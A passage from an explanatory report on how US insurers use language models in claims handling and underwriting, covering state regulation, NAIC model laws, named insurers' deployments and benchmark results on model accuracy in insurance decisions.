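# Language models in insurance claims and underwriting under US state regulation

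## Which decisions are at stake, and who regulates them?

Insurance companies in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to insure, what to charge and which claims to pay. Much of this work uses predictive models, such as pricing formulas and fraud-scoring models, which produce a score, class or estimate from past data. More recently, insurers have added language models (also called large language models, or LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. A language model can read a claim file, summarize a medical record or draft a letter to a customer.

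The states regulate these uses, mostly through statutes on unfair discrimination and claims handling that predate the software. Colorado has since added a law on insurers' algorithms and data. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators work together, has issued a model bulletin on AI for states to adopt.

### From application to claim

When a driver in Connecticut applies for car insurance, the insurer first decides whether to insure her and on what terms, which is underwriting. It may order a report on her driving record, or place her with one of several companies in the same group. Then it sets her price, which is rating, using rules it built beforehand from loss data. These rules adjust a base rate for where she lives and what she drives, and perhaps for an insurance credit score or readings from a device in the car. Underwriting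 and rating overlap, for example when an insurer sorts applicants into tiers.

Some months later she skids into a wall, damages the car and injures her shoulder. Her claim arrives with thousands of others. In claims triage, the insurer sorts these claims by complexity, urgency or suspicion of fraud and sends each to a fast track, an adjuster or an investigator. If hers goes to an adjuster, the next stage is adjustment, in which the adjuster investigates the loss, works out what the policy covers and settles on an amount. By now the file holds photographs, a police report, repair estimates and a lot of correspondence, the kind of material a language model can read.

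The shoulder needs surgery, which involves a second insurer, the one that covers her health. Before agreeing to pay, it checks that the operation is medically necessary. This check is called utilization review, or prior authorization when it comes before treatment. The NAIC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes prior authorization as a check on coverage as well as on medical need, safety and cost-effectiveness, so a refusal can rest on the wording of the contract or on a medical judgment.

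The claimant can see some of these decisions more easily than others. She will get a letter if her claim is denied, but she will probably never see a triage score that sent it to an investigator and delayed it by three weeks.

### Why the states are in charge

State supervision of insurance is older than most federal regulation of business. New Hampshire created the first insurance commissioner post in 1850, and by 1871 nearly every state had some insurance legislation, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2017). In 1868, the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that insurance was not interstate commerce, which put the industry beyond federal regulation.

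In 1944 the Supreme Court effectively reversed itself in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, applying the federal antitrust laws to an insurance association's dealings across state lines. The Congressional Research Service (2007) wrote that the ruling caused "significant apprehension" about whether the states could go on regulating insurance and taxing premiums. Congress responded by passing the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945.

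The Act, now the *Regulation of Insurance* (2023) chapter of the United States Code, subjects the business of insurance to state law. It also provides that no act of Congress invalidates or supersedes a state law enacted to regulate insurance unless the federal act "specifically relates to the business of insurance." A federal statute that never mentions insurers therefore ordinarily leaves state insurance law in force. Federal law does, however, govern much of health coverage through Medicare and the statute on employer benefit plans.

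Another clause of the 1945 Act gave states a reason to legislate by applying the federal antitrust laws and the Federal Trade Commission Act to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate it. A state that wanted to keep federal trade regulators out therefore needed its own rules. The model trade practices statute described below cites the 1945 Act in its opening section.

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) points out that insurance has no federal regulator comparable to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also records complaints that fifty sets of rules burden insurers with duplication and that state regulation does too little to secure nondiscriminatory outcomes for consumers.

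### What a department can do, and what the NAIC cannot

Each state has an insurance department or equivalent office that licenses the companies and agents doing business in the state and examines companies. It also reviews rates and filings for new insurance products, including policy forms (the contract wording), and approves them where state law requires approval. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, lists these powers in its review *National Association of Insurance Commissioners* (2026).

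Regulators use financial examinations to check whether an insurer can pay its claims, and market conduct examinations to review how it treats its customers, including its sales practices, underwriting, claims handling and compliance with state law. Connecticut's insurance department can open a market conduct examination as part of periodic monitoring or in response to customer complaints. Departments cannot read every claim file, so they choose their targets partly from data. The NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation* (2025) describes an annual statement in which insurers report uniform figures on claims and underwriting; 49 jurisdictions took part by 2024. Regulators also rank companies for closer review using weighted ratios computed from data such as complaints, premiums, losses and past regulatory actions (NAIC, 2022).

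With that way of choosing, a model that made an insurer slower or stingier across the board might show up in the annual figures, but the department might not notice one that mishandled a small group of claimants. It would then depend on complaints from people who may have no idea that a model was involved.

The NAIC is easily mistaken for a federal agency. It is a private, tax-exempt organization, dating from 1871, whose members are the chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Its committees draft model laws, and members who vote for a model commit resources to getting it passed at home. The aim, according to the NAIC's *Model Laws* page, is for a majority of states to adopt each model within three years and with few changes. But a model law binds nobody until a state legislature enacts it and the governor signs it, and legislatures may alter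 it or ignore it. (For a model regulation, the state's regulator takes the place of the legislature.)

Bulletins have even less legal authority. A department uses one to tell companies how it intends to interpret the law, and according to an archived NAIC page on model bulletins, they "do not generally carry the force of law."

### Two statutes that cover any technology

Two NAIC model laws matter most here, and nearly everything regulators now ask about AI refers back to them. The first, the *Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2021), forbids insurers, among other things, to misrepresent a policy's benefits or terms, or to refuse or limit an individual's coverage because of sex, marital status, race, religion or national origin. It also forbids unfair discrimination between people who belong to the same class and present essentially the same hazard, though the exact test for this varies by state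 and by line of insurance.

The NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997) began as part of the trade practices model and became a free-standing act in 1990. It governs what happens after a loss. Almost all states now have provisions on fair claims handling, most of them descended from the NAIC's drafting, as Backus and Woodrow (2021), in *A Roadmap for 50 States*, a guide by two practicing lawyers, observe. Four of its duties bear directly on the Connecticut driver. Her insurer must

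- acknowledge her communications about the claim with reasonable promptness;
- conduct a reasonable investigation before it refuses to pay;
- affirm or deny coverage within a reasonable time after finishing that investigation;
- promptly give a reasonable and accurate explanation if it denies the claim or offers a compromise.

None of these duties specifies how the insurer must do the work, but an insurer can fail each of them in a new way when a language model does part of it. For example, a language model can write a courteous, well-organized denial letter that cites the wrong exclusion and so does not give an accurate explanation. The duty to investigate is harder to assess because the NAIC model does not define a reasonable investigation. The commissioner would have to decide, on the facts of the case, whether an adjuster who read only a machine-written summary of the file had conducted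 one.

A single lapse is usually not enough for a violation. Under both model laws, an act becomes an unfair practice if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or so often as to indicate a general business practice. The second test seems more important for AI, because a faulty AI model or instruction can repeat the same mistake in every similar file, while a careless adjuster makes scattered mistakes. This is an inference from the wording, not a ruling by any court or commissioner.

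Under the claims model, the commissioner enforces the law and must give an insurer at least 30 days' notice of a hearing. A commissioner who finds a violation must order the insurer to stop the practice, and may also fine it up to $1,000 per violation, to a total of $100,000. For flagrant violations, the limits are $25,000 and $250,000. States set their own amounts, but fines on the model's scale would be small for a large company in an industry that took in $852.9 billion of property and casualty premiums in 2023. The order to stop probably matters more, as does the commissioner's power to suspend or revoke the license of an insurer that knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was breaking the law.

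Neither model gives policyholders a right to sue. The claims model advises any state that wants to create that right to use a different statutory scheme. It also defines "insurer" to include adjusters and third-party administrators, so an outside firm that handles claims has the same duties.

### What kind of system, and how much it decides

Regulators classify AI in insurance by what the system produces and by how much it leaves to a person. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, gave a useful account of the first criterion to the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) in August 2026.

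Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags. It might estimate the chance that the driver's claim is fraudulent. Generative AI creates new content, such as a summary of her file or a draft of the letter to her, and Imsirovic warned that its output "can sound confident when it is wrong." Agentic AI carries out several steps toward a goal and can act along the way. An agent might look up her policy, request the police report, update the file and issue a payment. With an agent, one error can cause others before anyone can step in. Imsirovic said, based on conversations with companies, that most agentic systems at insurers were still in early pilots. AM Best does not formally collect data on this.

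Language models can fall into more than one of these categories. A language model that writes a summary is generative AI, and many agents are built around a language model. An insurer can also use a language model to rate a claim from one to ten for suspicion of fraud, which is a predictive model's task. The distinction still matters because most documented disputes over automated insurance decisions concern predictive systems, and evidence about a scoring formula does not necessarily apply to a system that reads and writes text.

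The other line concerns the person. The August 2026 draft of the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a questionnaire examiners can use to ask insurers about AI, has three levels.

| Level | What the system does | Example from a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Provides information without suggesting a decision or action | A language model condenses a 200-page claim file for the adjuster |
| Augmentation | Suggests an answer to, or advises, the person who decides | The system proposes a settlement of $4,200, and the adjuster accepts or changes it |
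| Automation | Acts without human intervention | The system approves a windshield claim and pays it |

In the NAIC draft, a model that augments or automates decisions about consumers counts as having direct consumer impact, and insurers must report how many such models they use. Models that only support decisions are left out of that count. This is a weakness where language models are concerned, because a summary that recommends nothing but omits the one doctor's note supporting the claim may determine the outcome as much as a recommendation would. Imsirovic made the related point that, although a person remains in charge when models summarize claims or pull information from medical records for underwriting, that person's review is meaningful only if they have the information, time and authority to question the result.

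The type of system does not determine the stakes either. An agent that processes narrowly defined changes to existing policies may need less oversight than a predictive model that prices every new policy.

### Existing law and the language model

A state's insurance law can apply to a language model even if the state has not passed an AI law. The two model acts regulate what insurers do, so they cover a claim denial whether a clerk, a formula or a language model prepared it. In a February bulletin to all licensed insurers, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), the Connecticut Insurance Department wrote that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with all applicable insurance laws, and it cited the state's existing unfair practices act, including the part on claims. It also wrote that the rating laws, which prohibit excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory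 rates, apply regardless of the method used to set a rate.

The older statutes contain no instructions for testing a model before use or for recording which version handled a given claim, and the bulletin sets out what the department expects on such matters. The underlying duties, however, were in force before the bulletin. If a language model drafts the Connecticut driver's denial and gets the reason wrong, her insurer is responsible for the letter under the same provisions that would apply if an employee had written it.

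## What do insurers use language models for?

Insurers use language models to take reports of losses, extract facts from documents, find the policy wording that applies to a claim, summarize files and draft letters. In underwriting, they mostly use them to turn applications and records into data. Most public information about particular systems comes from insurers or the companies that sell the software, so it is better evidence of what a system does than of how well it works.

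### A claim, step by step

The table shows what each step would involve if the Connecticut driver's insurer built its whole claims process around a language model. It is a composite because insurers and vendors have mostly described one or two steps at a time. The last column applies the NAIC's three levels, although in practice each insurer classifies its own systems.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Level |
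|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A phone call or messages in an app | A claim record with the date, place, vehicle and damage | Automation, if the system files the claim itself |
| Extraction | Photographs, police report, medical notes | Named fields, such as injury type | Support |
| Retrieval | The facts of the claim and the policy | Clauses that seem to apply, perhaps similar old claims | Support |
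| Coverage summary | The fields and the clauses | A short note for the adjuster | Support, or augmentation if the note proposes an answer |
| Routing | The claim record | A place in the fast track, or with an adjuster or investigator | Automation, unless an employee confirms it |
| Draft letter | The insurer's position, its reasons and the policy wording | A letter to the customer | Augmentation if an employee reviews it, automation if not |
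| Payment or referral | An amount, or an open question | A payment, or a handover to an employee | Automation if the system pays, augmentation if it proposes a payment |

When a driver phones to report a claim, a language model can ask her what happened and write her answers into a claim record. Travelers, a large property and casualty insurer, has a voice assistant built on OpenAI's models that does this for auto damage claims. Travelers (2026) wrote in its February announcement that the assistant can also provide policy information and help customers decide whether to file. That advice matters more than the record-taking, because if the assistant wrongly told the driver that her policy did not cover the damage, she might never file, and an examiner reviewing denied claims would not find the error.

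Insurers use language models to extract information from claim documents such as police reports and doctors' notes. The insurer gives the model a list of fields to fill in, such as injury type, treatment status and stage of any lawsuit. In *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, a review for actuaries, Blier-Wong (2026) advises insurers to define each field first. A driver's description of pain, a doctor's diagnosis and an adjuster's opinion of the injury are different facts. If the model recorded all three as a confirmed diagnosis, nobody could tell from the record whether a clinician had verified the injury.

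The same fields can help the insurer estimate what the claim will eventually cost. An adjuster's notes may mention a worsening injury months before the payments rise, and a model that detects this would let the insurer set aside more money sooner.

Photographs often require a different kind of model, one that recognizes objects and damage in images. Encircle, a claims app, uses AI to turn data collected at the damaged property into a scope, a list of the repairs needed, and enters it into the estimating program Xactimate. A developer at the company told Jergler (2026), in *What Do AI Damage Estimates Bring to the Claims Table?*, that it produces roughly 1,000 scopes a day and that contractors' data are now "90% more accurate." Both figures are the vendor's own. Jergler also reports that in surveys by J.D. Power, a market research firm, some customers felt that nobody used or looked at the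 photographs they submitted. They were more likely to resent the effort of submitting them if they then had to take their car to a shop for a final estimate.

Retrieval means finding the parts of the policy that are relevant to the claim. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The system converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers. The driver's request for "a car while mine is in the shop" can bring up a clause headed "transportation expenses," which a search for her exact words would miss. An adjuster can search old claims in the same way, though a similar accident may have happened under a policy with different terms.

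A language model can then write an answer from the passages it receives, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The retrieval step is easier to reproduce later than the generated answer. Blier-Wong explains that an unchanged embedding model on the same setup gives the same numbers for the same text, while a model that generates text can answer the same request differently each time and can invent facts. An insurer that wants to show why an adjuster saw a certain answer has to keep the answer itself, because running the question again may produce a different one.

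A coverage summary combines the facts of the claim with the relevant policy clauses. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that such summaries for adjusters are one of the main uses insurers describe to him. A summary that lists the driver's deductible and rental limit is support, but adding a sentence that recommends a payment makes it augmentation.

Insurers can route claims using a predictive model's score, a language model's reading of the report, or fixed rules. According to Claims Journal's *Hippo Announces Rollout of AI-Driven Claims Workflow* (2026), the home insurer Hippo uses a conversational agent that takes the first report at any hour, organizes the information and routes the claim, leaving complex cases to human adjusters.

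Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives a fairly detailed account of letter drafting. The article is by the chief executive of Voltaire, which sells letter-drafting software to property and casualty insurers. In this account, people decide the coverage position. The adjuster enters the disputed items and the reasons for the insurer's position, and the software retrieves the policy wording and drafts the letter, which then goes through the insurer's usual review.

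The article recommends that insurers keep the information given to the system, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. This file would help an examiner but would need careful reading. If reviewers almost never change a draft, the drafts may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading them.

At the last step, the system pays the claim or refers it to an employee. Imsirovic's impression is that agentic tools are mostly in early pilots and are used mainly for lower-stakes work such as answering common questions. But insurers automated simple claims before they had language models. Alan Schnitzer, chief executive of Travelers, told investors in January 2026 that more than half of its claims were eligible for straight-through processing, which requires little or no work by an employee. Eligible customers used it about two-thirds of the time, according to Carrier Management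 (2026), a trade publication. Together, the two figures imply that roughly a third of the company's claims went through this way, or about 500,000 a year at its 2025 volume. Schnitzer did not attribute this to language models, so the figure does not measure their use.

### Underwriting: turning paper into data

An underwriter starts from a submission, which is the application and whatever else the applicant or broker sends. This may include an inspection report and a record of past losses for a restaurant's property policy, or years of medical records for a life policy. A language model can read this material and fill in fields, such as the age of a roof and the type of construction, or a list of diagnoses and medications.

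Imsirovic said that when insurers use AI in underwriting, they usually use it to extract data. He also said that companies typically tell him either that they do not use AI for underwriting or that they use it and monitor it. Companies that say they do not use it may be defining underwriting narrowly, since they could regard data extraction as clerical work that comes before underwriting.

The level depends on how the insurer uses the fields. If an underwriter compares them with the documents, the model provides support. If they go straight into a pricing formula that issues a quote, the whole process is automation, even though the language model has only copied data. An error in the roof's age would then change the price without anyone having looked at it.

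Travelers executives gave three examples on the same January call:

- In specialty insurance, AI cut the time needed to take in a submission "from hours to just minutes." The company has since extended it to renewals.
- In business insurance, generative AI agents search internal and external data to check that each customer is in the right business class. This is closer to a decision than data entry is, because the class affects the price.
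- In personal insurance, a predictive model scores every property account, and the accounts with the highest probable risk of loss go to underwriters when they come up for renewal. Generative AI then condenses the data on each account into a summary for the underwriter. Early results showed a 30% reduction in average handling time.

In the personal insurance example, the predictive model determines which homeowners an underwriter looks at, the language model affects what the underwriter sees, and the underwriter makes the decision. A regulator investigating a complaint about a refused renewal would need to examine all three.

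Researchers have also tested language models for pricing. Blier-Wong describes an experiment with a colleague, Kusmenko, in which a language model converted written descriptions of policyholders into numerical embeddings, which a standard actuarial formula then used to predict losses. The predictions were better than the conventional formula's, especially when data was scarce. No insurer was using the method to set prices, and it would be awkward to explain in a rate filing. A regulator can ask an insurer to justify a surcharge for an old roof, but a single number in an embedding may have no meaning that anyone can name.

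Some underwriting tools that executives discuss alongside generative AI are not language models. Kell (2025), in *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI*, reported that Allstate gets roof data from a start-up that uses satellite images, and can use the data to set home insurance rates without asking the homeowner. The feature was available in several states at the time, including Illinois and Tennessee. It analyzes images, so any dispute over it would concern the accuracy of the roof data rather than how a model reads text.

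### What named insurers have disclosed

Travelers has published more detail than most insurers. Its voice assistant for filing claims started in eight states and became available countrywide within two months, according to OpenAI (2026), which supplies the underlying models. OpenAI also reported that 85–90% of customers who use the assistant complete their filing through it. That figure excludes callers who never used the assistant and does not measure whether the claim records were correct. Travelers says that callers can speak to a live specialist at any point. Its announcement describes help with filing and follow-up tasks, and does not mention the assistant deciding coverage or setting payments.

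In July 2026 Travelers announced TravelersLLM, a language model trained on millions of its own documents. Employees are to use it alongside general-purpose models in underwriting, claims and service. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Builds Insurance-Specific LLM* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model outperformed commercially available ones on tens of thousands of insurance questions. Travelers ran the comparison itself and defined outperformance as better results at lower cost and greater speed, so it is unclear how much of the advantage was in accuracy. The company also described the model as a foundation for agentic applications.

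By January 2025, all 14,000 Allstate employees who investigate claims were using a generative AI tool for messages to customers, and the company was sending 50,000 messages a day, Kell reported. Futurism's *Denied by an Algorithm* says the tool is based on OpenAI's GPT models. Allstate has given conflicting accounts of who writes the messages. Tangermann, in *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*, reports that chief information officer Zulfi Jeevanjee told the *Wall Street Journal* that claims agents check the emails for accuracy "but they're not writing them anymore." A spokesperson later told Futurism that employees draft and send every email and can choose to use AI to improve clarity.

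Whether an employee or the software writes a denial letter matters for the duty to explain the denial accurately. An employee who writes the letter and uses the software to tidy the prose has already had to work out the reason, but if the software writes it, the employee's check is the main safeguard. Checking each message seems feasible at the scale Allstate described, which comes to fewer than four a day per employee if those 14,000 people send all of them. Neither account provides evidence on whether employees check carefully.

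Jeevanjee told Kell in 2025 that people were still making the decisions, but expected Allstate to eventually let AI "actually have the conversation and have the human in the background." Allstate has since moved in that direction for customer service, launching an agent called Ask Allstate that handles a variety of customer inquiries. It is also building ALLIE (Allstate's Large Language Intelligent Ecosystem). Hemenway's *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE* (2026) reported in August that ALLIE was not yet fully built or deployed. By early November, chief executive Tom Wilson said it had expanded to handle millions of service calls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026).

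Other parts of Allstate's program are still plans or expectations. Wilson said in August that ALLIE could make pricing and claims more accurate. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* that a personal assistant for customers is due in early 2027. Allstate intends it to work with other companies' assistants that customers already use, so one AI system may query another about a person's coverage.

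State Farm is using AI across its business, according to Schlenker's *AI is already penetrating the insurance industry* (2026), but it is also hiring more claims staff. On September 25, 2026, it said it would add about 3,000 people to its claims workforce of 30,000 through 2027. It expects to hire about 5,500 people in all, because it also has to replace those who leave. Insurance Journal's *State Farm to Increase Claims Workforce by 3,000* (2026) reports that the company handles nearly 11 million claims a year and describes its approach as "Human + Digital," pairing technology with employees' judgment.

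At Travelers, by contrast, claims call center staff has fallen by a third, and the company planned to consolidate four centers into two during 2026. The two cases are weak evidence of how language models affect staffing. State Farm attributed its hiring to growth, more complicated vehicles and repairs, and severe weather. Travelers reported its reduction a week after launching its voice agent, so earlier automation must account for most of it. Allstate's Wilson drew a more direct link in January 2025, saying that he had not fired people because of the email tool but needed to hire fewer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025).

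These companies sell mainly property and casualty insurance. For life and health insurers, the better evidence comes from surveys, which show how common AI is but not what any one company does with it.

### How many insurers use AI

State regulators, working through the NAIC, have surveyed insurers on AI and machine learning one line of business at a time.

| Line | Results published | Companies responding | Share | What the share counts |
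|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private passenger auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | Companies using AI, planning to use it or planning to explore it |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | Same as auto |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Same as auto |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 84% | Companies using AI |

The auto, home and life percentages include companies that only planned to explore AI, so use at the time was lower, perhaps much lower. These percentages are nevertheless often quoted as measures of use. Only the health percentage is limited to companies already using AI. Because of this difference, and because more than two years separate the first survey from the last, it is unsafe to rank the lines of insurance against each other.

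The headline percentages cover AI and machine learning in general, including fraud scores and pricing models, so none of them measures the use of language models alone. Auto insurers answered their survey before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the 88% figure provides almost no information about the systems described here. Even the health figure would count an insurer whose only AI was a predictive model.

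The NAIC's draft AI Risk Evaluation Supplement would have insurers count generative and agentic models separately from older statistical formulas and other machine learning in each area of the business, including claims, underwriting and prior authorization. The separate counts would cover only models with a direct consumer impact or a material financial impact, so they could miss tools that only summarize files for adjusters. Regulators would keep each company's answers confidential, so the public would learn the totals only if the NAIC or a state published them.

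## How accurate are language models at insurance work?

On the best public tests from 2026, the stronger language models get between three-quarters and nine-tenths of single insurance decisions right. They do much worse on cases that take many steps. Where researchers also tested people trained in the work, the people usually scored higher.

### Scores on whole decisions

The four tests closest to what insurers do all use invented cases. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities, has models settle claims. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) has models advise an underwriter. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) has models judge whether South Korea's national health insurance would pay for a cancer drug.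 *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) has AI agents review prior authorization requests as an insurer's staff would.

| Test | Cases | Reference answer | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InsClaimBench*: pay an auto, property or health claim? | 3,780 | Computed from rules set by claims experts | 6, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74–80%; 48–73% if the amount must also be right |
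| Dsouza and colleagues: advise on a business applicant | 300 | The fictional insurer's own rules | 13, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 30–90% |
| Seo and colleagues: is the drug covered? | 222 | National guidelines, applied by a researcher and checked by clinicians and a review nurse | 6, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 78–89% |
| *χ-Bench*: review a prior authorization request | 25 | A person's recorded walk-through, checked by health workers | 30 pairings of a model with agent software | 0–41% |

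In *InsClaimBench*, the models were better at deciding whether to pay than at working out how much. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best score on whether to pay (80.2%), but it got both the decision and the amount right in 64.3% of cases. Four claims experts, who together worked through about a tenth of the benchmark, made the right payment decision 96.8% of the time. The comparison favors the experts because they could consult the individual rules, while the prompt asking a model for its decision did not include their text.

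Small mistakes also add up over a whole claim. Each claim in the benchmark depends on about 23 yes-or-no judgments, such as whether the customer disclosed an illness truthfully. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.5% of these judgments right, but it got all of a claim's judgments right in 36.9% of claims. That is close to the roughly 35% expected if its errors fell at random (0.955 to the power of 23).

Dsouza and colleagues at Snorkel AI based their underwriting test on an invented insurer and had professional underwriters check that the tasks were realistic. One hard task is deciding whether an applicant counts as a small business. The model has to find the applicant's industry code, convert it from the 2022 classification to the 2012 one, look up whether revenue or headcount matters for that industry, and ask the underwriter for any missing figure. Another model played the underwriter and gave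 at most two facts at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 90.3% (the paper's text gives 88.3%), followed by GPT-5 and Grok 4 at 83.3%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The prior authorization scores look much worse, partly because *χ-Bench* is stricter. An agent passes only if it takes every required step in simulated insurance software and its notes and letters also pass a check. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 41.3%. An agent can fail without making a wrong medical judgment. Across all failed runs, including those in two other kinds of healthcare administration, the researchers attributed 35% to clinical reasoning and 23% to skipping a required action. They did not test people on the full set, so the agents' scores can't be compared with a human reviewer's.

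Models seem to be better at writing a prior authorization request than at judging one. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters on behalf of doctors for 45 physician-validated scenarios. They averaged more than 97% of the available points, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. The letters did need administrative details from other data sources.

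Scores on actuarial work, the calculations behind prices and reserves, show how quickly results go out of date. In November 2025, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced CUFEInse, a benchmark of 14,430 questions that insurance faculty had written or reviewed, and tested 11 models on it. Most scored below 40 out of 100 on actuarial questions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86. General-purpose models also did poorly on underwriting and claims decisions. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 60 on these, and in one case failed to apply a product's rule about high blood pressure to a customer who had declared the condition.

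By July 2026 the leading models scored higher than people on textbook questions. *INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) tested nine models on 12,050 questions from the exams of 16 actuarial associations. Five people with actuarial training answered a sample of 300.

| Type of question | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Standard knowledge and calculation | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Long business cases | 56.3% | 79.6% |
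| Spreadsheet and programming tasks | 69.2% | 84.9% |

The two benchmarks used different questions, so the difference between their scores does not reliably measure progress. The low scores on long cases matter more for insurers because a claim file is more like a long case than an exam question.

### Errors that matter in a claim file

Missing an exclusion can lead an insurer to pay a claim it should deny, and missing an exception to an exclusion can lead it to deny a claim it should pay. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on a clause based on London construction policies. The policy never pays to fix a defective part, but it pays for damage that the defect causes to other property. It excludes damage done only to reach the defect, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. That exception does not apply to design defects unless the project is worth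 at least £500 million.

In a study from Aethis, GPT-5.4 got 56 of 58 scenarios right in March 2026 and all 58 in April. On 20 harder scenarios, three of the four model setups approved the same excluded claim. This evidence is thin, because Aethis builds a rival rule-based system and the person who wrote the scenarios and answers is not a lawyer. But *InsClaimBench* also found errors about exclusions, with GPT-5.6 Sol misjudging whether one applied to an expense in 44% of the property cases that raised the question.

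Telling a model to look harder for exceptions can make it less accurate. When Simpson and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on invented rules for certifying spacecraft, its wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but it made 20 new wrong approvals, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

Models also invent terms. In the underwriting test, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products that the fictional insurer did not sell in 58–66% of product recommendation tasks. These products were common in the industry, so the models apparently relied on general knowledge instead of the company's guidelines. In the same way, a model could cite a standard exclusion in a denial letter when the customer's policy does not contain it. Most models were less accurate when the insurer's rules led to a surprising answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on the least surprising tasks to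 66% on the most surprising. An insurer with unusual policy wording can therefore expect lower accuracy than one with standard forms.

A model may also assume a fact that the file lacks. One drug in the Korean test is covered for recurrent cervical cancer as a second treatment. If the file does not say whether the patient has had a first treatment, the correct answer is that coverage cannot be determined yet. When files had gaps like this, the six models approved coverage in 28–50% of cases and refused it in no more than 5%. Of the 235 errors that Seo and colleagues analyzed, 83% came from assuming a missing fact. Instructing the models to check each condition in turn made no significant difference.

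None of these tests evaluates summaries of claim files, which are one of insurers' main uses of language models. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. Seo and colleagues cite a study in which language models rewrote clinical guidelines to make them easier to understand, and up to 20% of the revised subsections had omissions or changes of meaning. If a summary of the Connecticut driver's records left out an earlier shoulder injury, the adjuster would have no reason to look for it.

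A good summary can help a model. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice Guideline–Concordant Treatment* compared models' treatment choices for 80 heart-valve patients with those of a hospital team. It used Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models scored between −0.47 and 0.22 with the original medical reports, and up to 0.63 with summaries prepared by people and guideline text in the prompt. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are out of date. The comparison still suggests that tests with short, tidy inputs overstate how well a model would handle a raw file.

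The last kind of error is inconsistency when a model repeats the same case. In *χ-Bench*, GPT-5.5 passed 48% of the insurer-side reviews at least once in three attempts, but only 12% all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44% at least once and 40% every time. Two patients with identical requests could therefore get different answers from GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.6 would mostly repeat its mistakes. In the underwriting test, too, the share of tasks that the two best models got right fell by roughly 20% when they had to succeed four times in a row.

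Answers can also change because the vendor has changed the model. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 improved between March and April under the same model name, with no announced update. By April OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5.3, so they could not repeat their test of it. An insurer facing a complaint about a year-old decision could also be unable to rerun the model it used.

### What 2,000 errors cost

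Suppose a model decides 100,000 claims, 80,000 of them valid, with 98% accuracy. That is far higher than any model scored on *InsClaimBench*, but the model would make 2,000 errors. If each error involved $3,000, the total would be $6 million.

| | All errors are wrong payments | All errors are wrong denials |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses the $6 million | The insurer | Claimants |
| Share of those decisions that are wrong | 2,000 of 82,000 payments (2.4%) | 2,000 of 22,000 denials (9.1%) |
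| Who has a reason to look | The insurer | The claimant |

An insurer loses money on wrong payments, so it has a strong reason to audit them, but it keeps the money from wrong denials unless someone objects. If one claimant in ten objected and won, the insurer would pay out $600,000 and keep $5.4 million that it owed. A wrong denial of health coverage may also delay treatment, which can harm the customer much more than the bill.

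*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act as patient advocates, cites research showing that patients in households with incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. Errors that only the claimant can catch would therefore tend to go uncorrected for poorer households.

An auditor who reads 100 claims chosen at random would find about two errors in either scenario. If the errors are wrong denials, an auditor who reads 100 denied claims would find about nine. Overall accuracy is the same in both scenarios, so an insurer needs separate error rates for payments and denials.

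Models erred toward approval in some tests and toward refusal in others. In the Korean study, most errors on incomplete files were approvals. In the March round of *Confidently Wrong*, every error was a refusal of something the rules allowed, while the shared mistake on the harder construction scenarios was an approval. An insurer would have to use its own claims to measure which way a model errs.

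### Do reviewers catch the errors?

These tests do not answer the question, because none of them had people check a model's work. The experts in *InsClaimBench* worked without seeing any model's answers, and in the underwriting test a model played the human. The tests do give some reasons to expect that checking is hard:

- A correct result can hide faulty reasoning. In 48–67% of the *InsClaimBench* cases, depending on the model, the payment decision was right but at least one underlying judgment was wrong. A reviewer who checked only the decision would see nothing amiss, and the faulty judgment could produce a wrong answer on the next claim.
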